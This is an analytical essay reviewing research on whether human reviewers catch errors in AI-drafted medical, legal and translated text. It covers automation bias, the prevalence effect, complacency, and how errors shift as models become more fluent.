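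Other medical studies suggest that less experienced people have the most to gain and lose from AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of that improvement.

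Experts are also prone to the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies find that people override algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate than they are, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Experienced doctors may therefore reject more of a model's wrong suggestions partly because they reject more of its suggestions in general. To tell good judgement from general distrust, researchers have to count how often experts reject correct output as well as incorrect output. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was right, so their advantage was not due only to general distrust.

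There is little sign that knowing about AI helps professionals catch its errors. The doctors in Pakistan missed errors despite having taken their 20-hour course. Among the consultants, those with training materials did 10.6 points worse than those with GPT-4 alone. With about 120 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 point better to 22 points worse, so the training clearly didn't help as much as one would hope, but it would be rash to conclude that it did harm.

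### How much is due to automation?

Biro and colleagues did not test how well doctors check replies written by a nurse or a colleague. People miss errors in human writing too, so some of the misses may have nothing to do with AI.

The studies of consultants and student proofreaders compared people who had the tool with colleagues who did the same work without it, so they measure the effect of having the tool. The trial in Pakistan compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it measures how much the quality of the advice matters. Neither comparison measures whether people trust a machine more than they would trust a competent human assistant. To test that, researchers would have to give all reviewers the same drafts containing errors and tell half the reviewers that a colleague had written them.

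Suppose doctors in such an experiment missed 67% of errors in drafts labelled as AI and 60% in drafts labelled as a colleague's. Automation bias in the strict sense would then account for only seven percentage points. Most of the errors would be missed because busy people don't check finished text very closely, whoever wrote it.

There are some figures on how well people check human-written text, but they aren't a fair comparison with the 66.6% of errors that Biro's doctors missed. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* states that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but clinically important errors when a second person reads each report. A second reader's whole job is to find errors, whereas Biro's doctors were getting through their messages.

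A hospital deciding whether a doctor's approval makes an AI draft safe hardly needs to know why the doctor missed an error, since the patient receives the same wrong advice either way. The reason matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, because teaching doctors to distrust AI would be reasonable if they trusted it more than a colleague, but largely pointless if they skim everything.

### Results that point the other way

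Some studies have found no loss of accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, radiologists wrote some reports from a normal template and others from simulated AI drafts, some of which contained intentional errors. Accuracy was about the same with both. Radiologists have the scan open as they write, which should make errors easier to catch than in a legal memorandum, where the reader has to check each claim against a different document. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

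But the pilot was too small to be very reassuring. It compared 30 reports based on AI drafts with 29 based on the template. If AI drafts had tripled the share of reports with a serious error, from 5% to 15%, a study of that size would have missed the increase about three times in four.

A far larger trial appears to be better evidence against automation bias. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which took their history, suggested a diagnosis and tests, and produced a report for the specialist. The researchers trained a program to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot, but it did little better than guessing. The notes also did not differ significantly in any of five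 areas, including diagnosis and treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists were not directly adopting the AI's content.

The trial's evidence is weaker than that. The researchers did not plant any errors, and where specialists had written notes to compare, the chatbot's reports agreed with them more than 90% of the time. A specialist who copied a correct diagnosis would have written much the same notes as one who reached it independently. If the chatbot had been wrong about 5% of patients and the specialists had copied every one of those errors, only one set of notes in 20 would have changed, and a program comparing the notes as a whole could easily have missed the difference. The trial gives good evidence that the chatbot didn't transform how specialists write or practise, but little evidence about d. The specialists also spent an average of only 15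 seconds reading each report, so they may have relied on it very little, whether it was right or wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors made too little use of good AI output. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If the doctors with GPT-4 had deferred to it as readily as the doctors in Pakistan seem to have done, they would have scored much higher. How readily people accept AI output evidently depends on the task, how the AI presents its answer, and probably how much work it would take to disagree.

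Doctors' behaviour in real clinics also looks different from Biro's experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. Doctors might be more critical when the patients are real, but an unused draft is not necessarily one that a doctor had read and rejected, because the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. An edited draft can also still contain the error, as Biro's experiment showed.

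### Are the planted error rates realistic?

Four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, as were 12 of Dratsch's 40 suggestions (30%) and three of the six recommendations in the Pakistan study (50%). If real drafts are much more reliable, reviewers at work may behave differently from the people in these experiments.

For some medical documents, the lower end of that range may be about right. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which experts judged that 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' own reports missed a finding. The similar rates are another reason to want experiments on checking human-written text.

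AI-drafted patient messages probably contain errors too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared replies by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models with doctors' replies. The drafts frequently introduced errors and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, according to C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. "Frequently" isn't a rate, and not every error is as dangerous as overlooking ketoacidosis, but serious faults are probably common enough that Biro's drafts at least somewhat resemble real ones.

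An experiment with errors in a fifth of its documents may also be fairly realistic for some legal work. At the false-citation rates Liu and colleagues measured, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing a false one if an early GPT-4o model wrote it and a 49% chance if GPT-5.1 did, assuming the errors are independent. Both chances would be lower if false citations tended to cluster in the same briefs, and newer models may make fewer errors.

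When few drafts contain errors, experiments need many more reviews to measure how often people miss them. In Biro's study, 20 doctors reviewed 360 drafts in total, which gave 80 chances to see whether a doctor caught an error. If only one draft in 100 had been faulty, 360 reviews would have given three or four chances. Getting 80 would have taken 8,000 reviews, or 400 per doctor.

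## Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

In Biro's experiment, more than one draft in five contained a serious error. To find out whether the doctors would have missed a larger share of the errors if only one draft in 100 had contained one, researchers would have to show people the same errors less often. Nobody seems to have done this with people reviewing AI drafts. Psychologists have done it many times with pictures, and they usually find the prevalence effect, which means that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

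### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one display in 100 contained one, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later studies that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, luggage scans and skin lesions.

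Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which mammographers missed 30% of a set of cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, the gap can't be due to one set being harder to see. But a test session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain all of the gap.

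Detection can fall much further when targets are extremely rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed millions of searches by players of an airport security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This comparison is weaker than the mammography one because the rare and common items were different objects, and the rare ones may have been harder to recognise.

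Even with a mediocre AI, a lawyer may be checking for errors that are rare. If 10% of twenty-claim memoranda contain an error, only about one claim in 190 is wrong, which is half the lowest rate in Wolfe's experiment. It isn't clear whether a reviewer's attention depends on how often a claim is wrong or on how often a document contains an error. But rarity is a poor explanation for the errors Biro's doctors missed, because faulty drafts were common and the doctors' miss rate was still far higher than that of Wolfe's volunteers when targets appeared only 1% of the time.

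### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they called something a target and gave up sooner on displays where they had found nothing. Their ability to tell targets from other objects (sensitivity) stayed the same.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows how someone can miss more errors without becoming worse at recognising them. Suppose each claim in a draft arouses some suspicion in the reader, measured as a score. Correct claims average 0 and wrong claims average 2, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 2 between the averages is the reader's sensitivity. The reader flags every claim that scores above some cutoff, called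 the criterion. Because the curves overlap, any cutoff will let some wrong claims through and flag some correct ones.

If a share q of the claims are wrong, the cutoff that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

1 + ½ ln((1 − q)/q).

This gives 1.0 when half of the claims are wrong and 2.1 when a tenth are. For 1,000 claims, the results are:

| Wrong claims | Cutoff | Wrong claims missed | Correct claims flagged |
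|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 79 (16%) | 79 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 16 (16%) | 143 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 54 (54%) | 16 |

When wrong claims become rarer, a reader who raises the cutoff makes fewer mistakes overall than one who keeps it the same (70 instead of 159), but misses more than three times as many wrong claims. If only 1% of claims were wrong, a reader using the formula's cutoff of 3.3 would miss 90% of the wrong ones.

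In legal work, a missed error does more harm than a needless flag, because it can waste days, while a needless flag wastes a few minutes in a database. Raising the cutoff is sensible if the two mistakes do equal harm. With 100 wrong claims in 1,000, however, a reader who considers a miss nine times as bad as a needless flag should keep the cutoff at 1.0, and one who considers it even worse should lower it.

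Stopping early is a separate cause of missed errors. Even a suspicious lawyer who checks only the first twelve of the twenty claims will miss any error in the last eight. Wolfe and Van Wert's results did not fit a model in which prevalence affected only an overall criterion.

Researchers have proposed other causes too. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their answers. Some misses in simple searches may therefore be hasty key presses. These should matter less to a lawyer, who can reopen a memorandum before signing it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention,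 which seems a more plausible problem for someone several pages into a memorandum.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In some experiments, people looking for threatening faces, unethical research proposals or dots of a particular colour applied the label more readily as true examples became rarer. One explanation is that they got no feedback on their answers. Document reviewers seldom get feedback either, so they might start flagging trivial faults if a better AI makes fewer errors.

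However, people can show the usual prevalence effect without feedback if they know that targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. The experimenters announced the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of images and gave no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. (In a later field experiment, making cancerous cells more common in the feedback reduced misses.)

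A majority vote of seven students slightly increased misses at 10%, because most students were wrong about many of the same cells. A law firm doesn't need a majority, since one lawyer's objection is enough for someone to check the database. But if rarity makes every reader less suspicious of the same claims, a second and third reader will catch fewer additional errors than calculated for independent reviewers.

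### When the machine is usually right

People in these picture searches looked for targets without help from a machine. A reviewer of an AI draft checks work a machine has already done, so experiments on monitoring automation are closer to the reviewer's task in that respect.

In the best-known of these studies, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the alternating one.

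*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a version of the experiment with 24 people. Of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, the system caught 14 at high reliability, leaving two for the person, and nine at low reliability, leaving seven. People whose system alternated between the two levels were soon catching more than 80% of the failures it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose system stayed at one level. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the constant system improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than those who had used the alternating one.

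The experiment is evidence of complacency, but it doesn't show that rare failures are harder to catch. Among people whose system had constant reliability, those who faced seven failures every ten minutes did not do significantly better than those who faced two. They seemed to become complacent because the system's reliability never changed. However, with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and even its "high" reliability of 87.5% is poor by the standards of most equipment. The researchers suspected that complacency could limit people's performance after a total failure even with systems that were 99% to 100% reliable.

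*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies that tested more realistic levels of reliability. People again flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it, and realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring. Their monitoring also worsened with experience and was worse on more demanding displays. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which appears to describe the same two studies, found that people who reported more trust monitored less well. That alone doesn't prove trust caused the poor monitoring, because higher reliability also gives people less practice at spotting failures.

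All of these people were flying while they monitored. In the 1993 study, when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A lawyer who sets aside an hour just to check citations may therefore be less prone to complacency than one who checks them between phone calls. Bailey and Scerbo's results on demanding displays are less encouraging, because checking whether a case supports a legal argument is harder than noticing that a pointer has moved.

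### How uneventful checks teach trust

The clearest evidence that a run of true statements makes people check less comes from children. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd had 60 young children judge ten statements about animals. Half of the children heard only true statements, and the others heard some false ones. The children were then told that all aliens called zorpies had exactly three eyes under their glasses. They could look under the glasses of as many of the 20 zorpies as they liked before deciding whether to believe the claim.

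Children who had heard only true statements checked an average of 2.17 zorpies, and the others checked 6.63. A few children who checked all or nearly all of the zorpies raised the second average, and the difference was only about one zorpie by a measure less sensitive to extremes. But the difference remained when the researchers capped the highest counts. In a second experiment with 62 children, checking increased with the proportion of false statements, which ranged from 0% to 80%.

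The experiment measured how much independent evidence the children gathered, so it comes closer to measuring verification than most studies do. But the children were four to seven years old, and nearly all of them could tell which animal statements were false.

Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that telling students to check everything an AI produces can increase their trust in it when errors are rare. Universities that give this advice hope students will learn to check and will discover for themselves how unreliable AI is. Students have to catch errors to discover this, but as models improve, there are fewer errors to catch and the remaining ones are more plausible. A student who checks carefully will nearly always find nothing and become a little more trusting, even after missing an error. Checking also takes effort and now brings no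 visible reward, so the habit fades. Rowe would rather teach students which claims they can check independently, and have them practise where checking gives useful feedback.

Rowe offers no experiment, and part of the argument is weaker than it seems. A student who checks a claim against its source and finds it correct has learned something true about the AI, so the resulting trust is justified. The trust becomes excessive only because the student misses some errors.

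Reviewers see only the errors they catch. If p is the share of drafts that contain an error and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, the error rate appears to them to be p × d. Suppose p is 10% and d is 70%. The reviewer finds an error in 7% of drafts. If a better model lowers p to 1% and d falls to 40%, the reviewer finds an error in 0.4% of drafts. The actual error rate has fallen by a factor of 10, but to the reviewer it appears to have fallen by a factor of 17.5.

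A clean record is weaker evidence of accuracy than it feels. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 drafts and finds no errors. If the checks catch every error, the lawyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 6%. If they catch only 40% of errors, that limit rises to nearly 15%.

People don't need to catch many errors to stay wary. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and found that a failure of the aid affected trust and complacency more strongly than its correct recommendations did. Noticing one invented citation might therefore undo the effect of many clean drafts on a lawyer's trust.

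### Tests on text

Few experiments have varied how often text is false. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes a large survey experiment and a replication with paid incentives, in which people saw news feeds made up mostly of true headlines or mostly of false ones. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever kind was less common, so people who had seen mostly true headlines were more likely to believe a false one. Using a model of the decisions, the researchers attribute this to people's first intuition about a headline, which adapts to what they have been reading. Judging a headline is more like rereading a draft than verifying it, so the result suggests that rereading would catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve. It doesn't show whether people would also look up fewer sources.

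Lee et al. found something similar in an online experiment with 499 people. A run of false health and science information made people more likely to judge later information false, and their judgements also became more accurate. Greater suspicion alone might not have improved their accuracy, because they would also have rejected more true statements.

An experiment on email comes closer to office work. In *Hacking The Human*, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people handle 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and an attack was significantly more likely to succeed when the rate was 1%. But according to the security company Kaspersky, there were only 33 participants, all students. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% result comes from 11 students who each received three attacks.

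One experiment varied the error rate of AI drafts, but the reviewer was also an AI. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked AI-written financial briefs against company accounts. Its instructions stated the error rate and counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. The model checked more when the stated rate was higher. The paper acknowledges that this is not direct evidence about people. The model was also told the error rate, whereas a lawyer has to infer it from experience.

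The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would give lawyers the same faulty memoranda mixed in with different numbers of correct ones, and record which errors the lawyers caught and which sources they opened. Nobody has run it, perhaps because realistic error rates would require so many reviews.

### Does a lower detection rate mean more escaped errors?

The number of errors that reach a court or a patient depends on both how many there were to begin with and what share reviewers catch. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes much the same argument about lost practice as Bainbridge did, and concludes that "capability and oversight risk rise together". Lost practice could well lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, but better AI wouldn't necessarily make documents less safe, because there may be fewer errors to catch.

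If p falls from 10% to 1% and d falls from 70% to 40%, the reviewer has become much worse at catching errors, missing 60% of them instead of 30%. Yet the share of documents that go out with an error drops from 3% to 0.6%. For escaped errors to increase, the share of errors that reviewers miss has to grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks:

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁) > p₁/p₂,

where 1 marks the old system and 2 the new one. In this example the error rate fell tenfold and the miss rate only doubled.

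More documents can go out with errors only if the model's error rate is higher than the share of documents that used to go out with errors. A model that makes errors in 1% of drafts can't put errors into more than 1% of finished documents, even if nobody reads them. So if 3% of documents used to go out with an error, that model must be an improvement. A model that makes errors in 5% of drafts might not be, because if the share of errors that reviewers catch fell from 70% to 30%, 3.5% of documents would go out with an error. These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful, and reviewers could catch a smaller share because the errors are subtler as well as because they are rarer.

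By this test, the prevalence effect in Wolfe's experiment was much too small to increase escaped errors. The miss rate rose about fourfold while targets became 50 times rarer, so missed tools fell from 35 per 1,000 displays to three. In the email experiment, too, a student who received three attacks could let through three at most, while one who received 60 would have had to stop 95% of them to let through no more than three.

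If half as many drafts had been faulty, at most 11% of the replies sent by Biro's doctors would have contained a serious error, down from about 15%, even if the doctors had stopped reading the drafts altogether. Becoming less attentive does more harm when reviewers start out careful. If they miss only 5% of errors and the error rate then halves, more errors will get through than before once they miss over 10%.

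The comparison is closer in the airport game. An item that appeared in 1% of searches and that players missed 8% of the time would get through in eight of every 10,000 searches. One that appeared in 0.15% of searches and that they missed 73% of the time would get through in eleven. But 1% and 0.15% are only the limits of the two groups, so either the rarer or the more common items could actually get through more often.

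In at least one experiment, a better AI led to worse results. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically, and improved as they went along. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which makes sense if they had the most judgement to contribute.

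## Are the errors left in a better draft harder to see?

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors in a better draft because the remaining errors are harder to see. If an improved model stops making obvious mistakes before it stops making subtle ones, the detection rate will fall even if reviewers stay just as alert. Reviewers will probably also spend longer searching.

A better model usually changes both how rare and how subtle errors are, so the two effects are hard to separate. The longest record of professionals correcting machine-written text comes from translation, where machine output became fluent around 2016.

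### When bad writing was a warning

Before AI, an editor could often find weak content by looking for weak writing, because the same ignorance or haste caused both. A junior lawyer who hadn't understood a case tended to describe it vaguely, and one who was in a hurry left typing errors as well as wrong dates.

Suppose 20% of the paragraphs in a junior's memoranda are clumsy, and those paragraphs contain 60% of the errors. A partner with time to check only 20% of the paragraphs can read the clumsy ones and cover 60% of the errors. If a language model writes the memoranda, every paragraph reads well, and a random 20% of them will contain only about 20% of the errors. Each error may be no harder to recognise than before, but the partner can no longer use clumsy writing to choose which paragraphs to check.

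Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that people easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, though it offers no measurements. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people judge answers from several language models over three rounds. They report that the models' errors shifted from plain factual mistakes towards fluent distortions of meaning, and that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the tasks and the scoring method also changed each round, so the study can't show that better models caused either shift.

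### One lookup or an hour of reading

A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching a database for a minute or two, without knowing any employment law. If the case is real but doesn't support the claim, the same search will find it and give false reassurance. To catch the error, the lawyer has to read the decision, which may be forty pages long, and recognize that the employer owed thirty days' notice only because it had promised this in a contract.

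Medical notes can contain similar errors, and how hard an error is to see depends on what the reader already knows. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a consultation. Two of them rewrote the patient's history as examination findings, so their notes of telephone consultations recorded physical examinations. The doctor who took the call could spot this at once, but another doctor reading the note a month later would have little reason to doubt it.

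### When machine translation became fluent

Older statistical translation systems worked phrase by phrase, using pairings that were common in existing translations, and their sentences were often visibly broken. Neural systems, which Google introduced in 2016, write much more natural sentences. Translators have corrected the output of both, a job they call post-editing.

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) reports a repeat of a 2014 experiment with a newer system. In both experiments, Japanese students majoring in English corrected a machine translation of the same 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. The first experiment had 43 students and the second had 28.

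| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (77.7%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Effort, compared with translating from scratch | 75% | 79% |

Students missed a larger share of the major errors in the fluent draft, but the translations they finished from it contained fewer than half as many major errors as those from the less fluent draft. Yamada reports in the conclusion that the difference in correction rates was not statistically significant.

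Even if the difference is real, the students may not have become less careful. Suppose the ten errors in the neural draft were as hard as ten of the 31 in the statistical one, and students corrected 68% of each ten. The students in 2014 would then have corrected about 82% of the other 21. Removing those 21 easier errors would lower the correction rate from 77.7% to 68% without any change in how carefully students read.

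There is some evidence that the errors left in the neural version were harder to see. Two of the passage's 26 segments accounted for 52% of the errors that students left in that version, and the same two had been the worst in the statistical version. In one, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer", Jobs's other company. The neural system wrote that Amelio had moved there, which sounded natural, and most students left the sentence alone. The other segment concerned Jobs's credit as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the system wrote that he had become a member. Students edited this segment more than average, but some who noticed the error replaced the wrong verb with another wrong one, meaning "invested money".

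Yamada also found that the neural system's errors resembled the students' own. Both mostly distorted the meaning, whereas the statistical system often left words untranslated or got the grammar wrong. A student who would have misread "turned to" is unlikely to notice that the machine has mistranslated it.

If the errors left in a better draft are harder to see, reviewers who know the subject should catch more of them. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how translators and language-technology researchers corrected neural translations of scientific abstracts in the researchers' field. On the abstracts that both groups edited, the translators left 131 machine errors unchanged and the researchers left 68. The difference probably overstates the value of general subject knowledge, because Minder and colleagues had encouraged the researchers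 to edit abstracts of their own papers, whose intended meaning they already knew.

### Is fluent output slower to correct?

Yamada's students reported roughly the same effort with both systems, although the neural draft had 27 errors in total and the statistical one had 43. Much of the work is reading the original and the translation, which takes about as long with either draft, so the similar effort may not mean that each error in the neural draft was harder to find.

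Studies of professionals mostly show that better machine translation saves time. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 translators work from English into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting the output of one of two neural systems. In every language, the translators worked faster with the system that scored better on automatic tests of quality, with median speeds 17% to 33% higher. If that system's errors took longer to find, the delay was smaller than the time it saved elsewhere. However, the researchers didn't assess the finished translations, so the translators may have been faster partly because they missed more errors.

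*Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) did assess quality. Four translators at a Swiss bank each translated parts of four German financial texts, using neural machine translation for two of the texts but not the other two. They had their usual database of past translations for all four. With the machine's drafts, the two who translated into French produced 934 words an hour instead of 585, an increase of 59.7%. The two who translated into Italian produced 495 words an hour instead of 453, an increase of 9.3% that could be due to chance, and one of them was slower with the drafts.

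University lecturers who didn't know which texts had involved machine translation gave those texts equal or slightly better marks overall. The average in French was 4.50 out of 6 with or without it, while in Italian it was 4.88 with it and 4.75 without. This is evidence against the idea that fluent drafts make finished work worse, but the lecturers gave separate marks for coherence, cohesion, grammar, style and cultural adequacy, and none specifically for accuracy. If a smooth sentence gave the wrong interest rate, that might have lowered the overall mark, or the lecturers might have missed it too.

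Small improvements in an already good system may not save any time. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) tested 13 neural systems with 15 professional post-editors, who corrected Czech translations of eight English documents. Another 17 professionals then revised the corrected translations and marked any errors. Better systems led to fewer changes, but their quality had no clear relationship with editing time. Across all 13 systems, each extra point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a human translation, was associated with 0.044 seconds more work per word. Among the best eight, it was associated with 0.514 seconds less.

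Zouhar and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a system's quality and the severity of the errors the second group marked. The post-editors may have brought every draft up to about the same standard, or they may have caught a smaller share of the errors in the better drafts. The experiment didn't track individual errors from the draft to the finished text, so it can't show which happened. Only one person edited each system's version of each document, so differences between editors could also have hidden a moderate effect.

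The software recorded how long editors paused between opening a segment and making their first change. The pause is only a rough measure of the time spent finding an error, because it includes ordinary reading and the first change might be stylistic. The average pause was 0.55 seconds per word with one system and 2.31 with another, though their BLEU scores were almost the same (36.4 and 37.4). Because the pauses varied so much between systems with similar scores, they can't show whether errors in better systems' output took longer to find.

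Earlier comparisons of statistical and neural systems also disagree. Läubli and colleagues describe a 2017 study of educational texts in which the more fluent neural output saved no time because it contained more omissions, additions and mistranslations. In a 2018 study of literary translation, statistical output saved 18% of the time and neural output saved 36%.

Professional translators miss errors in fluent translations that they could have fixed. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in neural translations and gave them to 24 professionals to correct. In one sentence, they deleted the "no" from "no significant differences". Translators who saw highlights on suspicious words edited 16–20% more of these errors than those who saw plain text. Restoring the "no" takes no specialist knowledge, so the translators who left errors like it probably hadn't noticed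 them.

### Translations by language models

Recent studies of language models provide less complete evidence. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, had 20 students correct ChatGPT-4.5's Spanish translations of a 127-word German news story about inflation. They concluded that students tended to trust fluent output even when it subtly distorted the meaning. Of the 132 items they recorded, about 67 involved errors by ChatGPT, 28 were new errors that students introduced, and 37 were harmless changes of wording.

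The study doesn't give a reliable detection rate. All 132 items came from 12 students. The other eight supposedly made only correct and necessary changes, but a successful correction should have counted as an item, so either their drafts contained no errors or the count is incomplete. The 28 new errors still show that people can damage a good draft while trying to improve it.

A better draft might instead free people to attend to finer points. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) found that translators added the most emotional intensity when they edited GPT-4's drafts, and suggests that this was because they had fewer basic errors to fix. But more of the original's emotional peaks survived in the edited GPT-3.5 versions, perhaps because translators revised the rougher drafts more heavily. A weaker system did worst, with 31% of the peaks surviving. Emotional vocabulary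 is not a measure of accuracy, and both explanations came after the results, so this is only weak evidence that a slightly rough draft may sometimes get closer attention.

### Do people accept more when checking is harder?

A reviewer who knows that a claim is hard to check may accept it without checking. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task, and they proposed that the complexity of verification was an important cause. If they are right, a misdescribed case is dangerous both because a lawyer needs longer to expose it and because the lawyer is less likely to try.

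However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found no effect of task complexity, though the researchers had expected one. People using prescribing software missed errors when it gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but they did so no more often when the task was more complex or when they were interrupted. This doesn't refute Lyell and Coiera's proposal, because the alert for a complex prescription isn't necessarily hard to check. It does suggest that making a task harder overall doesn't necessarily make people more likely to accept the software's mistakes.

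### Can people see what is missing?

Fluent text can also hide gaps. A clumsy system that drops a phrase may leave a broken sentence, but a fluent one can leave out a fact and still write a complete sentence. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

There is little evidence that people find missing content harder to catch than false content. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught both at about the same rate. Those doctors, however, could compare each draft with a short written message, whereas a doctor approving a note after a 20-minute conversation has to remember what the patient said.

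Doctors' own notes also leave things out. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades. Some omissions are reasonable, since a good note is shorter than a conversation, but a doctor who would have left out a fact is unlikely to notice when the AI omits it.

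Having something to compare the draft with may help people notice what is missing. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted notes often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted. First-year medical students who used these drafts to revise notes they had already written generally maintained the quality of their notes. Software designers have also begun to detect omissions separately from hallucinations. Fox and colleagues report that CARE, a 2026 system by Bedi and colleagues, uses different detectors for each. The CARE result does not measure how often people find omissions.

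### How the mix of errors changes

The federal appeals court's remark about false quotations and misstatements of law suggests that legal errors are shifting from invented cases towards real cases that are misdescribed. But nobody seems to have used the same method to classify the errors of successive legal research tools, so the size of the shift is unknown.

Yamada's comparison is one of the few to classify errors from two generations of a system. Major errors fell from 72% of all errors in the older generation to 37% in the newer one. The errors left in a better draft can therefore be harder to catch but still do less harm on average.

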